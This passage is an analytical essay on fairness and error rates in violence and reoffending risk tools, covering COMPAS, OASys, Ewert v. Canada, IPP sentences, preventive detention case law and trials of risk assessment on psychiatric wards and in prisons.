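The Toronto study cannot show which explanation is right. A larger share of patients in some groups may really have been violent, perhaps because they reached hospital only when they were very ill. Staff may also have been quicker to medicate patients who arrived with the police, which would have prevented attacks and made correct predictions look false. Because the researchers worked from past records, the study does not show whether staff using the model would have secluded more Black or Middle Eastern patients.

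### Arrests and convictions as proxy outcomes

Parole tools have the same weakness, because an arrest depends on what the police do as well as what the person did. Suppose half the people in each of two groups commit an offence after release. If the police catch 60% of the offenders in one group and 30% in the other, the recorded reoffending rates will be 30% and 15%. A model trained on those records would predict twice the risk of reoffending for the first group.

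Biased policing can affect a risk score twice, because earlier arrests or convictions are inputs and later ones are the outcome it predicts. Melissa Hamilton and Pamela Ugwudike, legal scholars quoted by Statewatch, raise this concern about OASys. An ordinary accuracy check would not detect the problem, because a prediction of arrest counts as correct even if biased policing led to the arrest. *Improving police recorded crime data for domestic violence and abuse* warns that a model trained on officers' notes can also pick up differences in how they record incidents involving different groups.

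The size of the distortion depends on the offence. Police find most drug offences by looking for them, so drug arrests largely reflect where officers search. Victims or witnesses report many serious assaults, so arrests for violence are a better, though still imperfect, proxy for offending. Arrest records can also make violent people in a neglected neighbourhood look safer than they are, if police solve fewer attacks there.

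### Why the error rates come apart

Even with perfect records, a tool usually cannot be equally accurate for two groups in every sense. Suppose it flags 60% of the people who will be violent in each group, and half of its flags are correct in each group. The groups' base rates are 30% and 15%. For 1,000 people in each:

| | Base rate 30% | Base rate 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Violent, flagged | 180 | 90 |
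| Violent, not flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Not violent, flagged | 180 | 90 |
| Not violent, not flagged | 520 | 760 |
| False positive rate | 26% | 11% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, yet a harmless person in the first group is more than twice as likely to get one. The general formula is

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × true positive rate

where p is the base rate and PPV is the positive predictive value. To see where it comes from, start with the correct flags, which make up p × the true positive rate of the whole group. Multiplying by (1 − PPV) / PPV gives the wrong flags, and dividing by 1 − p gives the share of harmless people who get one. If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool makes no false positives at all.

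A prison service could equalise the false positive rates by raising the cut-off for the first group. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, bringing that group's rate down to 11% would lower its true positive rate from 60% to about 37%. Wrong flags would fall from 180 to about 74, but the tool would miss about 70 more people who go on to be violent. Flags would also no longer be equally accurate in both groups, with about 60% correct in the first and 50% in the second. Two people with the same risk could get different labels because they belong to different groups.

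A related theorem by Kleinberg concerns scores rather than flags. *Refocusing algorithmic fairness on feature-level bias* summarises it as showing that fairness measures cannot all be met when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

### The COMPAS dispute of 2016

This conflict became widely known through an argument about COMPAS, the tool in the *Loomis* case. In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) called COMPAS biased against Black people. They compared two people, each arrested in Florida over property worth about $80. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend and scored 8 out of 10. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted some tools and scored 3. Two years later, Prater was back in prison and Borden had not been charged with any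 new crimes.

The pair is weak evidence of racial bias because Borden was also much younger, and ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* identifies age as the strongest predictor of a higher score. Better evidence comes from comparing people in Broward County whom COMPAS had scored before trial. ProPublica treated medium and high scores as a prediction of reoffending, which it defined as a new arrest within two years.

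| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders the tool missed | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Angwin and colleagues stressed that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have a medium or high score. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the scores corresponded to similar rearrest rates in both groups, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with medium or high scores were rearrested. Both claims are true of the same data. COMPAS also ranked people by risk about equally well in the two groups.

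Most of the gap in false positive rates follows from the difference in rearrest rates. If COMPAS had flagged 72% of white reoffenders, as it did Black reoffenders, and 63% of its flags had been correct in both groups, the formula gives a false positive rate of about 27% for white defendants and still 45% for Black defendants. This calculation takes the rearrest rates as given, so it cannot show how much they reflect policing.

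ProPublica's data also had an error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the journalists had kept too many reoffenders in the sample, which raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this barely changed the false positive rates, which depend only on people who did not reoffend, so the complaint about unequal errors still stands. But with the corrected rearrest rate and the same error rates, the share of all flags that are correct (the positive predictive value) would fall from 61% to about 52%.

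An earlier study of 532 men in a work-release programme, cited by ProPublica, showed a similar pattern. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised, which is related to the tool in the Massachusetts case, wrongly classified 42.7% of African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7% of white men and 25% of Hispanic men.

### OASys and ethnicity

In England, the National Offender Management Service tested the first version of the OASys Violence Predictor on 92,514 cases from 2004 to 2006. The tool ranked Black and mixed-ethnicity people by risk less accurately than white people, although its average predictions were close to the actual rates for all the main groups.

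| Ethnicity | Cases | AUC for violence | Predicted violent reoffending | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 75,006 | 0.744 | 30.6% | 29.5% |
| Asian | 2,661 | 0.723 | 22.0% | 21.5% |
| Black | 3,361 | 0.713 | 26.7% | 27.0% |
| Mixed | 1,485 | 0.707 | 32.5% | 32.1% |

A group's AUC can be low simply because its members have similar risks, which makes them hard to rank. The analysts adjusted for this by calculating what each group's AUC would be if its scores were spread like those of white people. After the adjustment, they still named the lower accuracy for Black and mixed-ethnicity people as a main concern.

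Recorded violent reoffending by Black people was slightly higher than OASys predicted, so the scores did not, on average, exaggerate it. But OASys was less accurate at distinguishing Black people who would reoffend from those who would not. A parole board using it would therefore refuse some safe applicants and release some dangerous ones. Statewatch is right that the scores were less accurate for Black and mixed-race people, but its warning that OASys tends to produce scores that are too high does not describe this gap.

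For non-violent offences, proven reoffending was 2.2 percentage points higher than predicted for Black people, 3.4 points higher for Asian people and 2.6 points lower for white people. Either the tool missed some real risk factors or the authorities caught a larger share of the offences committed by Black and Asian people. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations using only a database of proven offences.

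These figures are twenty years old, but the tool remained in use. Craik, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Revalidation*, checked the same version on people who began community sentences or supervision in the second half of 2018. They found it well calibrated overall and rated its ranking of people by risk "acceptable". A newer version did better, but HMPPS had not introduced it because of pressure on resources. Good overall calibration is mainly evidence of accuracy for the largest group. White people made up 81% of the older sample, so the tool could be badly wrong about everyone else without changing the overall result much.

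### Ewert v. Canada

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder, went to court over the five psychological and actuarial tools that Canada's prison service had used to assess him, including a psychopathy checklist and the VRAG. He argued that nobody had shown the tools worked for Indigenous people, and that the results had harmed his security classification and his chances of release. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) raises the same worry about American tools, which may perform less well for minority groups because researchers developed them mainly on white people.

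A Canadian statute requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible". In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held by seven votes to two that this duty covers the results of risk tools as well as facts such as names and convictions. The service had known since 2000 of concerns that the tools might be less accurate for Indigenous people, but kept using them without checking whether they were, which the Court held was a breach of the statute. The two dissenting judges thought the duty concerned record-keeping, not the validity of the tools.

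Ewert also claimed that the tools violated his constitutional rights to liberty and equality, but those claims failed. Although the trial judge had found that the tools were susceptible to cultural bias, the evidence did not show that they overestimated Indigenous people's risk, and they might have underestimated it.

Ewert's equality claim and his claim under the statute differed in who had to do the research. To win on equality, he needed evidence of harm that only a large study could provide, and the prison service held the data. Under the statute, he only had to show that the service had not done this research. Other countries could usefully require the same of their prison services, because a single prisoner can hardly measure a tool's error rate for his own ethnic group.

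The ruling declared that the service had broken the law, but did not order it to release anyone or abandon the tools. The service could comply by researching the tools, though the court added that it might have to stop using one if the results were bad enough. Later Canadian studies have generally found that such tools predict reoffending by Indigenous people, but often less accurately than they do for other people. In 2022 the Auditor General of Canada found that the service was still sending Indigenous and Black people to higher-security prisons in disproportionate numbers. That finding partly concerned a security rating scale that Ewert had not challenged.

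### Which measure of fairness matters

People who side with Northpointe argue that a parole board needs a prediction of 40% to mean 40% whoever the applicant is. Otherwise, the board will be too harsh to one group and too lenient to another. The philosopher Brian Hedden supports this view with an example. People in two rooms each hold a coin with a known bias, and a predictor gives everyone the exact chance that their own coin will land heads. This seems perfectly fair to each person, yet the predictor's false positive rates will differ between the rooms if one has more of the heavily weighted coins. Hedden concludes that calibration within each group may be necessary for fairness, but that equal error rates are not.

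People who side with ProPublica object that a man who would never attack anyone is at greater risk of losing his liberty because others in his group are violent, or because the police arrest them more. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that the positive predictive value is relevant to what we should believe about a flagged person, while error rates are relevant to what we should do, because they show how a policy distributes the harm from mistakes.

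Hedden's example shows that unequal error rates can arise without unfairness. But it relies on knowing each coin's true bias, and nobody knows a prisoner's true risk. When the outcome is a re-arrest or a nurse's incident report, a gap in error rates may come from how the outcome was recorded. Equalising the error rates would not necessarily help, since *Refocusing algorithmic fairness on feature-level bias* also reports a warning that equalized odds can mislead when unfair treatment has affected the outcome.

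If staff will read the scores as probabilities, an institution should make sure they are calibrated in each group. It should also investigate any gap in false positive rates between groups, more urgently when a flag has serious consequences. An unequal rate does little harm if wrongly flagged patients get an extra conversation with a nurse, but a hospital should not use the flag to lock patients in a room until it can explain the gap.

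### Race, sex and diagnosis as inputs

Removing race from a model does not make its predictions independent of race, because other variables can be correlated with it, such as housing, earlier convictions and whether police brought the person to hospital. Leaving race out may also make a model less fair. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people, a past arrest is weaker evidence of violence for a Black man than for a white man, and only a model that includes race can give the arrest less weight.

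That argument works only if the outcome is recorded without racial bias. A model that predicts future *arrests* would learn, from data shaped by the same policing, that being Black raises the risk, so it would raise his score instead of lowering it. PRIME could have the same problem on a ward, because it uses race to predict what staff will log.

There is also a strong objection in principle to using race to predict violence. *Buck v. Davis* (2017), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned Duane Buck, a Black man on death row in Texas whose own lawyer had called a psychologist who gave evidence that being Black made future violence more likely. The court held that no competent lawyer would have introduced such evidence, and Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the law punishes people for what they do, not who they are. An American parole board that used race to raise someone's score would almost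 certainly lose in court. Using race to test a tool is different because it doesn't change anyone's score.

Courts have been more willing to accept the use of sex in risk scores than the use of race. In Broward County, Florida, 47.5% of the women whom the COMPAS risk tool rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. A tool that ignores this difference overstates women's risk. In State v. Loomis, the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the defendant's objection to the use of sex, reasoning that including it made the scores more accurate.

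One possible compromise is to use a separate model for each group, which requires enough data on each. The National Offender Management Service (NOMS) found some signs that risk factors differ between ethnic groups, but separate tools did not improve prediction enough to justify their use. A violence model for women alone had an AUC of 0.758 on new cases, compared with 0.754 for the shared model.

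Diagnosis is harder to exclude from a model, because it affects treatment and some disorders do raise the short-term risk of violence. But a diagnosis depends partly on a clinician's judgement. *Disparities in Mental Health Care* describes a study at an American hospital in which African American patients were more likely than white patients to be diagnosed with schizophrenia, although population surveys find the disorder equally common in both groups. A model that uses the diagnosis would carry that disparity into its risk scores. A hospital could test whether diagnosis still improves predictions when the model already includes the patient's behaviour over the past day. If it adds little, there is no good reason to keep it, especially since the use of disability to justify detention is disputed.

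### Whether human judgement would be fairer

Abandoning a biased tool helps only if staff would make fairer decisions without it. The Toronto study gives little reason to expect that, since the nurses' ratings and the model erred for many of the same groups. But the nurses were using the DASA checklist, so the study doesn't show how they would have judged patients without one.

Staff and judges can also introduce bias when they depart from a score. The Auditor General of Canada found that prison staff overrode minimum-security recommendations from the rating scale, and chose a higher level, more often for Indigenous people than for others. The economist Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a recommendation for lenient bail for a moderate-risk defendant if the defendant was Black.

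The legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues that the problem is prediction itself, because anyone who forecasts from an unequal past, with or without a computer, will project that inequality into the future. Returning to intuition, on this view, would only make the inequality harder to see. This is largely right, as researchers could measure COMPAS's errors because they had 11,757 usable pre-trial scores.

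Making bias visible helps only if somebody acts on it. A model trained on prejudiced nurses' notes can spread their prejudice to every patient, in percentages that look objective. A hospital choosing between nurses and a model should have both assess the same patients and flag the same number of them. It should then compare how many patients each wrongly flagged in each group, judged by an outcome that the nurses did not record themselves.

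### Matching the remedy to the cause

A gap in error rates can have several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

| Cause | Remedy | What the remedy leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Staff log the same behaviour differently for different patients | Count only clearly defined physical violence, and have reviewers who do not know the patient's ethnicity check a sample | Incidents that nobody logged |
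| Arrests reflect where police look | Predict serious violence instead of all offending, and compare the results with victims' reports | Unequal enforcement in the person's earlier record |
| Police bring in some groups more readily | Replace "arrived with police" with what the person did beforehand | Bias in the police account of it |
| The tool was built on few people from the group | Collect more data, then test and refit the tool for that group | Differences too small or varied to model |
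| Base rates really differ | Change the cut-off, or make the consequences of a flag milder | The underlying causes, such as unstable housing |
| Staff respond differently to the same score | Publish overrides, seclusion and parole refusals by group | Bias in the score |

Developers often try to correct the model's output directly, without finding out which cause produced the differences between groups. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* describes an attempt to train a heart disease model to make similar errors across groups, using the records of more than 250,000 patients. The differences by sex and age shrank substantially, but those by race hardly changed. Even if the method had also worked for race, it would have equalised errors only as measured against the recorded outcome. On a ward with a biased incident log, the error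 rates could then look equal while the model still flagged harmless minority patients more often than other harmless patients.

All of these checks require the institution to know which group each person belongs to. NOMS had no ethnicity recorded for about 10% of its cases. In a study of police notes on domestic abuse, victims' ethnicity was missing so often that the researchers could not tell whether their models worked equally well for everyone. A hospital that hesitates to collect such sensitive data can store them apart from patients' notes and use them only for testing. The EU's AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to use data on ethnicity and health to find and correct bias if other data would not suffice and strict safeguards are in place.

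## What is owed to people flagged as high risk

A hospital or prison service could equalise its error rates across all groups and still confine many people who would have harmed nobody. What it owes those people depends partly on why it is holding them and partly on what it does with them after flagging them as high risk.

### The reciprocity argument

In the invented prison, a parole board that kept all 340 flagged prisoners would be holding 270 who would not have been violent. Nobody can pick out the 270, so whatever the state owes them it has to give to all 340. The argument from *reciprocity* runs roughly as follows:

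1. The state confines a flagged person to protect other people.
2. He does not deserve this confinement, because he has committed no crime or has already served the punitive part of his sentence.
3. He therefore carries a burden for the benefit of others, and he may well be harmless.
4. People who benefit from a burden that someone else carries should make it as light and as short as they safely can.

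The state would then owe him treatment, humane conditions, regular review and a real way to lower his assessed risk. The forensic psychiatrist Nigel Eastman made a similar argument for psychiatric patients in 1994. Scotland's 2003 mental health law includes a version of it, requiring people who apply the law to consider the importance of providing proper services to patients under compulsion.

The second premise is false for a prisoner who is still serving time he deserves, so reciprocity gives him a weaker claim. Like every prisoner, he is still owed humane conditions. If a board refuses him parole because of a high score, he can also fairly ask what would lower it, because his next hearing will be a formality if nothing can.

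### Whether better predictions weaken the duties

Suppose a new tool raised the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who would attack someone, from 21% to 90%. A prison service might then conclude that it owed flagged people less.

If the state compensated people for mistaken detention, more accurate predictions would reduce the number of people it had to pay. But the second premise does not depend on accuracy. Even if a woman with psychosis would certainly attack her neighbour, she has done nothing to deserve confinement, and her neighbour benefits from it.

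The objection is stronger when the flagged person is responsible for his actions. A man who would choose to attack someone is partly responsible for his own burden, which may weaken his claim to comfort or compensation. He is still owed review and help in changing as much as before, because he could use both to end the burden himself.

Greater accuracy could make some duties more demanding. If a tool can detect within a week that a patient's risk has fallen, a hospital has less excuse for reviewing her case only once a year. If a model could estimate her risk with and without a treatment, a hospital that withheld the treatment would know that it was prolonging her detention.

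### Prisoners who could not take their courses

The European Court of Human Rights made part of this argument law in *James, Wells and Lee v. the United Kingdom* (2012). The three men were serving sentences of imprisonment for public protection (IPP), so only the Parole Board could release them once their minimum terms ended.

Under the original law, if someone committed one of 153 serious offences and posed a significant risk of serious harm, the judge had to impose a sentence of imprisonment for public protection (IPP) unless the crime called for a life sentence. If the offender also had an earlier conviction for a listed violent or sexual offence, the judge had to assume that he was dangerous unless this would be unreasonable. This assumption worked like a crude risk tool, with one static factor and a cut-off of one conviction.

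To be released, the men were expected to complete courses on their offending, which their local prisons did not offer. Wells came before the Parole Board in May 2007, eight months after his minimum term ended. The board accepted that the prison authorities had failed to move him to a prison with the right courses, but it refused to release him because without the courses he could not show that his risk had fallen.

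| | Time from sentence to end of minimum term | Further wait for a move to a suitable prison | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| James | About 1 year and 10 months | 5 months | €3,000 |
| Wells | About 10 months | 21 months | €6,200 |
| Lee | About 5 months | 25 months | €8,000 |

The court held that "a real opportunity for rehabilitation is a necessary element" of any detention justified solely by public protection. The men's detention was therefore arbitrary from the end of their minimum terms until the prison service began moving them toward rehabilitation. Lee's detention became arbitrary again when he waited another five months for preparatory work.

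The British government objected that such a ruling would free dangerous people who had not addressed their risk. The court answered that these men counted as dangerous largely because the statute required judges to assume they were. But it did not recognise a right to release. Prisons may make people wait a reasonable time for a course, and the detention became lawful again once the men had access. The awards were about €270 to €600 a month, too little to push a government into paying for courses.

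British courts had earlier found no breach of the right to liberty in these cases. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court reconsidered the question in later claims by prisoners that the authorities had not helped them progress towards release. It accepted that the authorities had a duty to give such prisoners a reasonable opportunity to rehabilitate themselves, but held that the remedy for breaching it was damages. In 2017 the court moved closer to the European court's reasoning, while stressing that detention becomes arbitrary only in rare cases.

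Access to a course is of little use if the course does not work. In 2017 the Ministry of Justice published an evaluation of the main treatment programme for sexual offenders in English and Welsh prisons. Over about eight years, 10.0% of the men who took it committed another sexual offence, compared with 8.0% of similar men who had not taken it. The study was not a randomised trial, so it doesn't prove that the course did harm, but boards had been treating completion as a sign of progress. In 2021 Beaudry and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of psychological programmes in prison. They found that the programmes seemed to reduce reoffending, but the benefit was no longer clear once they excluded the small trials.

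A prisoner flagged as high risk needs a course that he can get onto, that reduces his risk, and that his assessors will take into account. Scores from Louisiana's risk assessment tool, TIGER, don't reflect such courses, because nothing he does in prison can change the tool's inputs.

### IPP sentences since 2012

Parliament abolished the sentence of imprisonment for public protection (IPP) for new cases in 2012 but left existing sentences in place. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Offender management* (2026), prisons in England and Wales held 832 IPP prisoners on 30 September 2026 who had never been released, down from 6,078 in June 2012. Almost all of them must have been in prison for nearly 14 years or longer.

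That figure omits people recalled to prison after their release. There were 1,464 of them at the end of 2025, compared with 924 who had never been released, according to Russell Webster, who runs a website on drugs and crime. Recall doesn't require a new conviction, so someone who breaks the conditions of his release can go back to prison with no end date.

The people who remain are presumably those whom the Parole Board considers most dangerous, but the sentence itself may have contributed to that judgment. A man with no release date has good reason to despair, and if he turns to drugs or stops cooperating with staff, his assessors will probably record a higher risk.

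The Victims and Prisoners Act 2024 made it easier for people to finish the sentence after release. The Parole Board now considers ending supervision after three years instead of ten, and if it declines, supervision ends automatically after two further years without a recall. These changes cut the number of people serving the sentence in the community by about 65% but did little for people who had never been released.

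In 2025 a group convened by the Howard League and led by Lord Thomas, a former Lord Chief Justice, proposed that the Parole Board give each IPP prisoner a release date within two years and set out what had to happen before then. This comes close to what reciprocity requires, because both the state and the prisoner would have a deadline.

The government went further in August 2026. Shead (2026) reported in *More than 800 prisoners still serving indefinite IPP sentences* that some IPP prisoners would be among those freed under plans to ease overcrowding. Prime Minister Andy Burnham also promised a law to end the sentences before the current parliamentary term is over, according to The News International's *Andy Burnham vows to end indefinite IPP prison sentences* (2026). No such law appears to be in force yet. Andrea Coomber, the Howard League's chief executive, welcomed the decision in *Howard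 League responds to Prime Minister’s announcement on sentencing* and said ministers must now prepare people for release. That preparation is part of what the state owes them, since a man imprisoned in 2006 may never have used a smartphone or rented a home.

Courts are finding that some people should never have received a sentence of imprisonment for public protection (IPP). *Flaw in the IPP system* (Rozenberg, 2026) describes the case of Niki Dean Haycock, who got an IPP in April 2006 for offences that did not qualify for one. The Court of Appeal freed him in August 2026, after he had spent nearly 18 years longer in custody than he could have expected under a correct sentence. Parole hearings are a poor way to catch such a mistake, because the board assesses whether a prisoner is safe, not whether his sentence was lawful. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages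 of justice, has been reviewing IPP sentences, and 25 were referred to the Court of Appeal in 2026 (The Justice Gap, *25 IPPs referred to Court of Appeal this year*).

### Preventive detention in Germany

German courts can order preventive detention for dangerous offenders in addition to a prison sentence. The applicant in *M. v. Germany* (2009) was sentenced in 1986 to five years in prison for attempted murder and robbery, plus preventive detention. When he committed the crime, the law limited a first period of preventive detention to ten years. Germany abolished the limit in 1998, including for people already detained, and kept him in detention after his ten years ran out in 2001.

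The European Court of Human Rights found that extending a man's preventive detention in Germany violated his right to liberty, because the extension resulted from a new law and not from his conviction. The court also ruled that the extension was a retroactive penalty, although Germany called preventive detention a protective measure. It based this partly on how he was held. He lived in a separate wing of an ordinary prison, where he could wear his own clothes and had a few other privileges, but he got no special help to become less dangerous. The court awarded him €50,000.

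Germany also cited a rule that allows detention to prevent a crime. The court rejected this argument because the detainee's possible future offences were not "concrete and specific" as to place, time and victim. A risk score does not specify a place or victim either, so it could not justify detention under that rule.

Germany's constitutional court responded in 2011 by requiring a clear difference between preventive detention and prison, and the authorities then built new centres. One of the first residents was Daniel Ilnseher, who had murdered a woman out jogging in 1997, when he was 19. German courts had ordered his preventive detention only after he finished a ten-year juvenile sentence in 2008. In the new centre at Straubing, he had a 15-square-metre room with a kitchen unit and his own bathroom. The centre had 71 staff for at most 84 detainees, though by his count only 13 were therapists.

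In *Ilnseher v. Germany* (2018), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights upheld Ilnseher's detention in a preventive detention centre. He had a diagnosis of serious sexual sadism, and German judges had found a high risk that he would kill again. According to the court's *Subsequent preventive detention of convicted murder did not violate the Convention* (2018), the Grand Chamber reasoned that the focus on treating his disorder had erased the punitive element, so the detention was no longer a penalty. Preventive detention that does not aim to treat a mental disorder still counts as a penalty. Three of the 17 judges dissented at least in part.

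The ruling gives governments a reason to provide proper treatment, but it also shows a danger in the reciprocity argument. Under that argument, the state owes good conditions to people it may already detain. In Ilnseher's case, good conditions helped make his detention lawful, even though nobody had ordered it when he was convicted. A state could use the same reasoning to hold more people for longer if it housed them well.

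Psychiatric patients have a firmer right to treatment than prisoners do. *Rooman v. Belgium* (2019) concerned a German-speaking sexual offender whom Belgium had detained as mentally ill for about 13 years, mostly without therapy in a language he could speak. The Grand Chamber held that such detention must include treatment suited to the individual, and that his detention had been unlawful and degrading. In England, public authorities must provide free aftercare to people who leave hospital after detention for treatment. Prisoners released on parole have no equivalent right, although both groups may need housing and support to stay out of trouble.

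### What a flag leads to on a ward

Two randomised trials have tested whether patients and staff are better off when nurses use a structured risk assessment. In the first, published in 2008, Abderhalden and colleagues studied 14 acute admission wards in Switzerland, some of which chose the new method instead of accepting random assignment. Nurses on the intervention wards scored new patients twice a day for their first three days on a short checklist of warning signs such as confusion and verbal threats. When a patient scored high, the team had to discuss how to prevent violence.

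Severe aggressive incidents fell by 41% and coercive measures by 27% compared with the control wards. The remaining incidents were no less serious than before.

Van de Sande and colleagues published the second trial in 2011. It covered 597 patients on four Dutch wards over 40 weeks. The two wards that used structured assessment had 68% fewer aggressive incidents than the two that relied on clinical judgement, and their patients spent 45% less time in seclusion. But both pairs of wards secluded about the same number of patients, about equally often. The assessments may have helped staff decide when to end a patient's seclusion without changing whom they secluded.

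Both results are encouraging but not conclusive. They are better than one might expect from the Finnish admission ward, where staff often responded to a high score with medication or seclusion. But with only four wards, a new manager or a very disturbed patient on one of them could affect the results. The staff also knew which method they were using and recorded the incidents themselves. In Switzerland, the score came with a compulsory discussion, which may account for most of the benefit.

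No randomised trial of a machine-learning tool on a psychiatric ward appears to have reported results by early December 2026. Before replacing a nurse's checklist with software, a hospital should find out whether the software has the same benefits. A nurse who scores a patient has to look at the patient and may start a conversation, but has no need to do either if a computer reads the notes overnight.

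### Closer supervision and harsher custody

The best test outside hospitals of what happens after a machine-learning model flags someone as high risk was done in Philadelphia. The probation department used a random forest to identify people likely to commit a serious crime. Hyatt and Barnes then randomly assigned more than 800 of them to ordinary probation or to intensive supervision, which involved more frequent meetings and checks. After a year, the two groups had similar rates of new charges, including for violence, but the intensively supervised group absconded more, broke more rules and went to jail more often. On average, the extra supervision in this experiment burdened the people under it without measurably improving public safety.

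An earlier American experiment, which Petersilia and Turner reported in 1993, found much the same when it tested intensive supervision at 14 sites. Within a year, police had arrested 37% of the people under intensive supervision and 33% of the comparison group. The authorities had recorded breaches of conditions for 65% of the intensive supervision group and 38% of the comparison group. Close supervision reveals missed appointments and failed drug tests that would otherwise go unnoticed, and each one can send a person back to prison and raise their next risk score.

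Some supervision seems to reduce violence when it targets a specific cause. South Dakota required many people arrested for drink-driving or other alcohol-related offences to take a breath test twice a day, and those who failed spent a night or two in jail. Kilmer and colleagues estimated in 2013 that arrests for domestic violence fell by 9% in counties that adopted the programme. They compared counties over time, which is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but the result is plausible because drinking contributes to many assaults.

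Harsher custody does not appear to reduce reoffending, and may increase it. In a California experiment, officials randomly assigned 561 men whose scores called for a fairly high-security prison to either that kind of prison or a low-security one. Camp and Gaes found that the two groups broke prison rules at about the same rate, but after release the men from the higher-security prisons returned to prison at a rate about 31% higher. Chen and Shapiro compared American federal prisoners just above and just below the cut-offs for higher security. They found no evidence that stricter conditions reduced later crime, and some evidence that they increased it.

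These prison studies measured returns to custody or new arrests rather than violence alone. They provide little evidence about the most dangerous prisoners, whom nobody would place in low security for an experiment. The findings matter most for people near a cut-off. If a wrong flag puts such a person in a harsher prison and he comes out more likely to offend, the flag has helped create the risk it was meant to predict.

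### Two tools that change life inside prison

According to HMPPS, prison staff in England and Wales use the Violence in Prisons Estimator to choose people for support and wellbeing sessions. But the security-category tool that draws on the estimate may also suggest a stricter prison for someone with a high estimate and many past assaults. The Ministry of Justice's July 2025 press release, *AI to stop prison violence before it happens*, emphasises control, presenting the estimator as a way to supervise dangerous prisoners more closely and move people before violence escalates.

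A flagged prisoner could get a wellbeing session, a transfer to a stricter prison, or both. HMPPS should state which responses each level of estimated risk can lead to, because the case for acting on weak evidence is much stronger for the session than for the transfer.

Prisoners can lower their scores on the HMPPS estimator. Its inputs include days since the last recorded assault and the number of assaults in the past year, so a prisoner who commits no further assaults should see his score fall, even though his lifetime total stays the same. The estimator may be less reliable for people who move in and out of custody, because HMPPS trained it only on prisoners who spent at least 95% of the following year in custody.

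HMPPS reviews the model every 18 months and surveys its users. The ward trials measured assaults, but HMPPS has not published evidence that prisons using the estimates have fewer of them. The Ministry of Justice's *Principles to Practice* (2025) describes testing a new ethics framework on the estimator. Frontline staff, senior officials and academics helped design the framework, but the ministry does not mention asking any prisoners.

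Michigan was due to begin testing a new classification system at selected men's prisons on 1 December 2026. Cartwright (2026) explains in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that the state has four security levels for its general population, numbered I, II, IV and V. A man's level affects how freely he can move, how closely staff watch him and which activities he can join. The new system, developed with the non-profit Recidiviz, will use continuously updated data instead of information staff collect at scheduled reviews. The state has not said whether the classification tool itself uses AI.

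Frequent updates could let a prisoner whose behaviour improves move down a level without waiting months for a review, but they could also move him up after a single incident that he has had no chance to dispute. Men at lower levels can also have more access to vocational training and higher education. If a high score keeps a man out of the classes that would help him change, Michigan will have repeated the problem in *James, Wells and Lee*.

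The Michigan Department of Corrections expects the system to predict violence about 30% more accurately but has not explained how it calculated the figure. If the old system flagged 100 men and 10 went on to be violent, a 30% improvement could mean that 13 of every 100 flags are now correct and 87 are wrong. It could also mean that wrong flags fall from 90 to 63, or that the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.78, which would be a large improvement. As Cartwright notes, the department has also not said what data the system uses, whether staff can override it or how anyone will check it for bias. It should answer those questions before it extends the pilot, and it should count assaults and lost education places as well as correct predictions.

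### Changing the setting

All these responses treat violence as something within the flagged person. Starke, D'Imperio and Ienca argue in *Out of their minds?* that this is often a mistake. They draw on *externalism*, the view that nobody can fully understand a mental disorder by looking only inside the patient's head. Poverty, isolation and stress help cause and sustain disorders, which in turn affect how other people treat the patient. A model that leaves out these circumstances may make a social problem look like a psychiatric one.

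Starke and colleagues want models to include details such as a patient's housing, income, friendships and recent life events. They also prefer models that change over time and take account of protective factors, such as support after discharge. This is good advice for planning treatment, but it is riskier when a score can lead to detention, because a patient could then be kept in hospital longer for being homeless. If housing raises a patient's predicted risk, the hospital should treat that as a reason to find him somewhere to live.

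The setting also affects the risk of violence inside institutions. The Violence in Prisons Estimator does not account for how crowded a prisoner's wing is or how many officers work there. Suppose a man gets into three fights in a chaotic prison and then moves to a calm one. His estimate carries over, although much of the danger may have come from conditions in the first prison.

A large English trial shows that hospitals can reduce conflict without predicting who will cause it. Bowers and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 31 wards at 15 hospitals to a programme called Safewards or to a comparison programme about staff health. Safewards staff made ten modest changes, such as agreeing clear expectations with patients, softening how they refused requests and supporting patients who had received bad news. Every patient on the ward could benefit, and staff did not have to flag anyone as high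 risk. Relative to the comparison wards, conflict, which included aggression and rule-breaking, fell by about 15%, and restraint, seclusion and other containment fell by about 26%. Staff reported the incidents, so the true effects may be smaller.

Some patients are dangerous almost anywhere, and better ward conditions will not stop a man who believes that a nurse is poisoning him. A hospital still needs to identify those patients and protect others from them. But it can also use risk scores to look for patterns across the ward. If half of the high scores come in the hour before the evening meal, managers should find out what happens in that hour before they approve more medication.
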